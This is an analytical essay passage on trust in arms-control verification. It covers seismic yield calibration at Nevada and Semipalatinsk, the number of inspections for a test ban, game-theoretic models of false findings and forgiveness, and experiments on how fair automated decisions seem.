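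Governments could take some steps voluntarily. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), a speech to the Geneva conference, Floyd said the network could become more sensitive, at a cost, and called for dialogue in the meantime. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest reciprocal visits to the American, Chinese and Russian test sites. Rombach reports that the Biden administration had already invited observers to Nevada, but that China and Russia declined.

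Osugi suggests that advance notice of large chemical explosions might also prevent suspicions like these. It probably wouldn't have helped here, because the treaty's voluntary notices apply to explosions of 300 tonnes or more. A chemical blast that produced the June 2020 signal would probably have been far below that size, unless somebody had set it off in a cavity.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In an earlier dispute, both sides agreed that the tests had happened and argued only about their size. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country had to estimate the other's yields from seismic magnitude, using a formula of the form

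*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*,

where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the test site. Rearranging it gives the yield:

*Y* = 10^((*m* − *a*)/*b*).

The United States knew the yields of its own tests in Nevada, so it could work out the constants there. It had no comparable measurements for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in what is now Kazakhstan. The table uses constants that the seismologist John Murphy published for Nevada and that Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine published in 1992 for the Soviet site.

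| | Nevada | Semipalatinsk |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| *b* | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test | 5.68 | 6.08 |
| Yield of a test with magnitude 6.1 | about 490 kilotons | about 160 kilotons |

A Soviet test of magnitude 6.1 has an estimated yield more than three times the legal limit under the Nevada formula, but only about 6% over the limit under the Soviet-site formula. An error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the second estimate by a factor of about 1.4, so the true yield could easily have been legal.

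The difference comes from the rock deep under the two sites. Nevada lies above hot rock that absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves on their way to distant stations. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk is older and colder and lets more of the energy through, so an explosion of the same size looks larger there. American seismologists knew about this bias and made some allowance for it, but disagreed about how much.

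In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit. Many seismologists outside the government thought the evidence fitted compliance. The treaty remained stalled in the Senate, "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", as Michael Krepon wrote in a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. The treaty's protocol provided for the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests when they ratified it, so that each could calibrate its formula. By holding up ratification, the dispute also held up the data that might have resolved it.

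The two governments dealt with this in 1988 by calibrating before ratification. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans lowered an electrical cable into a hole near the explosive. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments recorded how quickly the cable shortened. A more powerful explosion crushes the cable faster, so the Americans could estimate the yield without relying on seismic waves that had travelled thousands of kilometres.

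Both governments had planned for yields between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Soviet-site formula gives a test in that range a magnitude between 5.95 and 6.08. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to those magnitudes would get between 320 and 470 kilotons and accuse the Soviet Union of a large violation. Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström found in 1989 that seismic estimates corrected for the site agreed closely with the cable measurement. This strongly supported the correction, though one test could check the formula at only one yield.

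The two countries then agreed on a new protocol that allowed on-site measurements of larger tests, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. The calibration could settle much of this dispute because the main uncertainty was technical and both governments were willing to let in each other's scientists. Warmer relations between Washington and Moscow also helped.

The Lop Nur case lacks both conditions, but it has a similar calibration problem. For the magnitude of 2.75, the Soviet-site formula gives a yield of about 5 tonnes and the Nevada formula about 36. Neither formula is reliable for such small explosions, but the gap shows why even an exact magnitude wouldn't give an accurate yield without local measurements.

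### Three inspections or seven

The first attempt at a complete test ban failed partly over how much uncertainty each side would accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. The gap mattered to both governments because, as Daley points out, inspectors could also spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

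A simple calculation shows why seismology couldn't settle whether there should be three inspections or seven. Suppose that 100 tremors a year could be either earthquakes or tests, and that inspectors choose at random which ones to visit. If one of the 100 is a secret test, they have a 3% chance of visiting it with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. If ten are, the chance of visiting at least one rises to 27% with three and 53% with seven.

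Seven inspections are clearly better than three for catching violations, but the calculation doesn't show that seven is enough or that three is too few. A government that thinks one secret test would be harmless might accept three, while one that fears a single test could change the balance of power would not be satisfied even with seven. Better instruments could reduce the number of ambiguous tremors, and inspectors would be more likely to catch a violation if they visited the most suspicious ones first. The two governments would still have to decide what chance of missing a test they could accept, and how much spying they would tolerate to reduce it.

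They never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

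## How accuracy and fairness affect trust

A government's trust in monitoring can mean that it believes the monitor is accurate, accepts a finding that goes against it, or is willing to stay in the agreement, and it can do any of these without the others. Accurate instruments and fair procedures may therefore secure one kind of trust but not the rest, although supporters of better monitoring often assume that they will lead rival governments to trust the results. Koech's own expert agreed that the blood values were abnormal, but Koech rejected the finding of doping. The United States left the Open Skies treaty even though it had approved the sensors on the aircraft. A government might also accept a minor finding that it thinks is wrong, because arguing would be more trouble than complying.

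### How false findings end agreements

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, where firms agree to produce less to keep prices high but cannot see how much the others produce. Green and Porter (1982), in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members see only the market price. A low price might mean that a firm cheated or that demand was weak. If the firms ignored low prices, cheating would be profitable, so they start a price war of fixed length whenever the price falls below an agreed level. With this threat in place, nobody cheats, but price wars still break out when weak demand pushes the price below that level. The firms can work out that everyone complied, but they have to fight the price war anyway because otherwise the threat would not deter cheating.

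Two states with an arms agreement are in much the same position, since no higher authority enforces it. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, analysed such agreements and found that the better the verification technology, the less often states will use it. This is probably because a state facing a good monitor seldom cheats, so the other side has less to check.

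False findings can end an agreement that both states want to keep. Suppose that two compliant states each have an independent 5% chance every year of a false finding against them, and that either finding ends the agreement. The agreement then has a 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% chance of ending each year, so it lasts about 10 years on average. If careful review cuts each state's chance to 1%, the agreement's yearly chance of ending falls to 1.99% and its average life rises to about 50 years.

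An alarm alone can damage trust before anyone has made a finding. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligent AI would be a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by cheating even if it knows that the other will comply. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. The invented payoffs below describe a trust dilemma.

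| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 3 | −7 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If *q* is the probability that the other state is holding back, this state should hold back only if

3*q* − 7(1 − *q*) > 2*q* + (1 − *q*),

which means that *q* has to be above 8/9, or about 89%. A government that is 95% sure of its rival will hold back. An alarm as strong as the one for the invented farms, which multiplied the odds of a violation by eight, would reduce its confidence to about 70%. It would then start racing, although both governments preferred restraint and neither had cheated.

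Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could prevent a race to build superintelligence by showing each side that the other is holding back. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, that governments understand this, and that governments care most about survival. But a government that expected to win the race safely might prefer racing whatever its rival did, and verification alone would not keep it in an agreement.

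### The cost of review and the case for forgiveness

Reviewing alarms makes agreements last longer, but it also delays the response to real violations. Suppose an alarm comes two months after a violation begins. The violator gains 1 unit a month until the other side responds, and the response then takes away 10 units. If the review takes three months, the violator gains 5 units and loses 10. If it takes nine months, the violator gains 11 and comes out ahead. The review therefore has to take less than eight months for the violator to end up with a loss. The agreement could allow a longer review by requiring the accused to stop the disputed activity in the meantime, but an innocent party would then lose months of legitimate work.

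A cautious reviewer can also encourage cheating. O'Neill gives the example of a seismic network combined with a right to drill for radioactivity whenever the recordings suggest a nuclear test. Drilling would prevent nearly all false accusations but might miss some explosions. In a numerical example of a similarly cautious system, false accusations fall by 13.5 percentage points and correct ones by about half a point. The monitored party anticipates this caution, so the chance that it cheats rises from 12.5% to 14.3%, but both sides still prefer the more cautious system.

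Making the response temporary, like the cartel's price wars, also limits the damage from false findings, but the suspension has to be long enough to deter violations. Suppose a year of cooperation is worth 1 to each state, a violation brings a one-off gain of 1, and the monitoring body finds against 90% of violators. If each state also faces a 5% risk of a false finding, a violation raises the chance of a suspension that year from about 10% to about 90%. With a one-year suspension, a violator therefore loses about 0.8 on average, which is less than the gain. With a two-year suspension, it loses up to 1.6, which is enough to deter.

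| Response to a finding | If each state's yearly risk of a false finding is 5% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement ends for good | It lasts about 10 years | It lasts about 50 years |
| Both sides suspend it for two years, then resume | They cooperate 84% of the time | They cooperate 96% of the time |

Forgiveness works best when a suspension does little lasting harm. Two countries that pause inspections for two years can restart them, but a country that spends those years building missiles may not want to destroy them. In a race to superintelligence, two years without limits might make the agreement impossible to resume.

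Smaller responses also help a government that is unsure what to do. O'Neill distinguishes ambiguity (uncertainty about whether the other side cheated) from ambivalence (uncertainty about how to act). If the only choices are to end the treaty or say nothing, a government that thinks a violation is 50% likely has no good option. A demand for records or an extra inspection would be a reasonable response to that level of suspicion, even without more evidence.

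A state might commit a series of small violations and accept a small penalty for each. Keeping a record of findings would help. If a compliant state has an independent 5% chance of a false finding each year, it has about a 9% chance of receiving two or more in ten years. At 1% a year, the chance is only 0.4%, so a second finding would justify a much stronger response. But false findings would not be independent if a permitted activity triggered the monitor every year.

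### What makes an automated decision seem fair

In these models, a finding is a signal about whether somebody cheated. People also care how an authority reached its decision, and several experiments have tested which features of an automated process they consider fair.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people online about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had refused with the help of software. They varied four features of the story:

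- whether the bank explained how each fact about Kim had counted and what would have changed the result
- whether an employee checked the cases in which the software had low confidence
- whether Kim could appeal, and if so whether by sending more information for a fresh assessment or by asking a different person to decide again
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday

This produced 24 versions, and each participant read one. The researchers measured the size of each effect with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that one feature explains after setting aside what the others explain. Explanations affected how fair the bank's information seemed (0.22), and the chance to appeal affected how fair the procedure seemed (0.14). The two kinds of appeal worked about equally well. The employee's checks had no detectable effect, and a separate analysis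 gave evidence that they made no difference, favouring "no effect" over "some effect" by about seven to one.

Participants thought Kim had more of a voice with an appeal, but still not much. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated this −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with a chance to send more information and −0.65 with a new human decision.

Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) argue in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that an explanation may give people no effective voice unless they can also contest the decision. They add that people need to know why the developers chose particular data and methods. In the loan experiment, an appeal had the same effect on perceived fairness with or without an explanation. That isn't strong evidence against their argument, because the participants only read about an appeal. Someone making one needs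 to know what to dispute, as Deanna Amato would have. In interviews by Yurrita and others, 21 people who had rented out their homes asked for help in understanding a decision, support in contesting it and clarity about who was responsible.

In a much larger experiment, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested what kind of explanation works. They showed 4,250 people in Germany official decisions about moving an asylum seeker, allocating a nursery place and admitting a university student. Some letters carried a human signature and others said the decision was fully automated. Each letter either gave no reasons, said the authority had followed the "applicable regulations", cited a general rule, or gave reasons specific to the case. In the nursery example, a specific reason was that none of the centres the mother had chosen had a free place.

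Giving specific reasons for automated decisions raised their perceived fairness by 1.1 to 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Specific reasons also made human decisions seem fairer, but by less. People rated human decisions as fairer overall, but specific reasons narrowed the gap from about half a point or more to about 0.2 points.

The statement about "applicable regulations" raised the rating of automated decisions by 0.3 points, although it gave the applicant almost no information. A monitoring body could therefore make its decisions seem fairer without making them easier to check, so satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for published error rates.

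### Does a human decision-maker help?

The finding that human oversight had no effect is surprising, since many laws treat a human decision as a safeguard. A newer experiment found a large effect in a case close to compliance monitoring. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version the system decided by itself, while in the other it only raised an alarm and an official then judged the case.

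People rated the version with an official as more competent and more benevolent than the fully automated version, with effect sizes of 0.32 and 0.18 on a similar measure. They also rated its integrity higher, although the researchers had not planned that test in advance. Its benevolence rating was still negative, at −0.49, compared with −1.68 for the fully automated version.

The official's role probably explains much of the difference from the loan experiment. The bank employee looked only at cases in which the software was unsure, while the city official decided every flagged case. The questions also differed, since participants in the newer experiment were asked about the decision-maker before they were asked about fairness. Earlier research is just as mixed. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which human oversight and a right to a hearing made automated decisions seem fairer, while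 the loan paper cites one in which no form of appeal did. People probably value a human who can change the result more than one who occasionally checks the machine.

People also seem to want human judgment when models disagree. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public what should happen when two equally accurate models give different answers about the same person. Most favoured leaving the decision to a human expert. They strongly opposed choosing at random or using the original model. Such disagreements can be common, but a monitoring body that runs only one model would not see them. On one dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, the choice among similarly accurate simple models can change the prediction for 44% of cases.

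The reason for an error can matter as well as its size. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about cancer-detection systems that were more accurate for one racial group than for another. Participants were more willing to accept the gap if it seemed to come from a harder task, and less willing if it seemed to come from unbalanced data. Producer countries might likewise object less to forest-map errors on shaded coffee if they occur because it is hard to see under trees, and more if they occur because the mapmakers neglected to collect data there. But the participants came mainly from engineering mailing lists, student housing and data science groups, so the result may not hold for the general public.

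Older research on human decisions suggests that fair procedures matter most when the outcome is bad. People who lose are more likely than people who win to ask how the authority decided and whether it treated them properly. The 2023 loan paper cites research in which people with a strong influence over the process were more likely to see a bad outcome as fair. This is encouraging for monitors, since a finding of violation is always bad news for the accused. But the loan experiment could not test whether fair procedures matter more after a bad outcome, because the bank refused Kim's loan in every version.

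### Evidence or alliance?

A sceptic would say that governments believe findings against their rivals and reject findings against themselves and their allies, and that accuracy therefore persuades only governments that haven't taken sides.

The reactions of accused states are poor evidence of how accuracy and fairness affect trust, because an innocent state and a guilty one would both object. China's denial of a nuclear test at Lop Nur and Iran's attack on the IAEA's report are examples. Votes by other governments are more informative. The IAEA board's resolution against Iran in June 2025 passed with 19 members in favour, three against, including Russia and China, and 11 abstaining. The Security Council's vote on the laboratories in Ukraine split similarly.

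Some of this pattern would appear even if every government judged the evidence honestly, because governments start with different expectations. The table shows how three governments should revise their expectations after an alarm. "Strength" is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

| Government | Probability of a violation before the alarm | After an alarm of strength 20 | After an alarm of strength 870 |
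|---|---|---|---|
| Friend of the accused | 0.1% | 2% | 47% |
| Undecided | 20% | 83% | 99.5% |
| Rival | 90% | 99.4% | 99.99% |

The weaker alarm moves the undecided government by 63 percentage points, the rival by about 9 and the friend by only 2. So the sceptic is right that moderately good evidence mainly persuades the undecided, but this can happen without bias. The stronger alarm, which matches the evidence Kimpson and colleagues hoped to collect from a power meter in a day, also leaves the friend seriously worried. Greater accuracy can therefore persuade governments not persuaded by weaker evidence, as long as they believe the published error rates.

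Interests still affect what governments do with their beliefs. In O'Neill's model, a government that sees little value in a treaty and great danger in violations will accuse on weaker evidence than one that values the treaty highly. Both might think a violation 60% likely but vote differently. A government may also believe a charge against an ally but refuse to say so.

Allies may also agree with each other because they have seen secret evidence, as some NATO governments apparently had in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. A voting record therefore doesn't show whether a state sided with its allies out of loyalty or because it had better information.

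Findings that go against a government's interests are a better test. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash off southern Africa that looked like a nuclear explosion, and some commentators suspected South Africa or Israel. A White House panel concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear test, but several American intelligence and laboratory analysts thought it was. Critics noted that confirming an Israeli test would have been awkward for President Carter. The cause remains disputed, so nobody can show that politics led the panel to the wrong answer, but the evidence was weak enough that politics could have influenced its conclusion.

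The evidence was much clearer for a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the Reagan administration called a violation of the treaty limiting missile defences. O'Neill notes that the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such treaties, agreed. The group had reason to defend the treaty's record, so its agreement suggests that good evidence can persuade people who would rather not believe it. The Soviet government denied the charge for years, then admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

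Moscow had also denied that a military laboratory caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. In both cases the accused government knew the truth long before admitting it, so more accurate monitoring would not have given it new information. The admissions probably came because new leaders wanted better relations with the West and had less to lose from admitting what their predecessors had done.

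These cases support a weaker version of the sceptic's view. Alliances and interests strongly affect whether a government accepts a finding, especially a finding against itself, but strong evidence can persuade outsiders who don't want to believe it. Three Cold War cases can't show how often that happens.

### From people to governments

The experiments on fairness measured what individuals thought of someone else's case, usually within minutes of reading about it. They did not measure whether anyone complied with a decision or stayed in an agreement. Henning and Langenbach cite research linking fair treatment to obedience to the law, but that research is also about individuals rather than states.

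Governments have scientists, lawyers and often their own satellites, so a polite reference to "applicable regulations" is unlikely to persuade them. The rental researchers suggest that even the version with an official may have scored badly on benevolence because residents cannot choose another city administration. Governments, by contrast, can leave a treaty, and a fair hearing will not keep them in if they expect to do better outside.

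Reasons and hearings can still help governments, whether or not they make the process feel fair. Detailed reasons let a government's experts check a finding. A hearing can uncover an innocent explanation and keep a false finding from ending the agreement. Both also give leaders something to show a sceptical parliament or public. The experimental results probably apply best to those domestic audiences, who can block a treaty or press a government to leave it.

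In the rental experiment, people who agreed with the city's rule rated the integrity of whoever enforced it slightly higher, by about a quarter of a point for each extra point of agreement. Governments similarly seem to trust monitors that enforce rules they like.

Researchers could test the sceptic's view more directly by giving officials from several countries the same fictional treaty dispute. They could vary whether the accused was an ally or a rival, how accurate the monitor was, and whether the accused had a hearing. They could then ask each official how likely a violation was, whether the official's government should vote for the finding, and whether it should stay in the treaty. If a more accurate monitor changed the officials' estimates of likelihood but not their votes, they would be believing the evidence but still voting with their allies.
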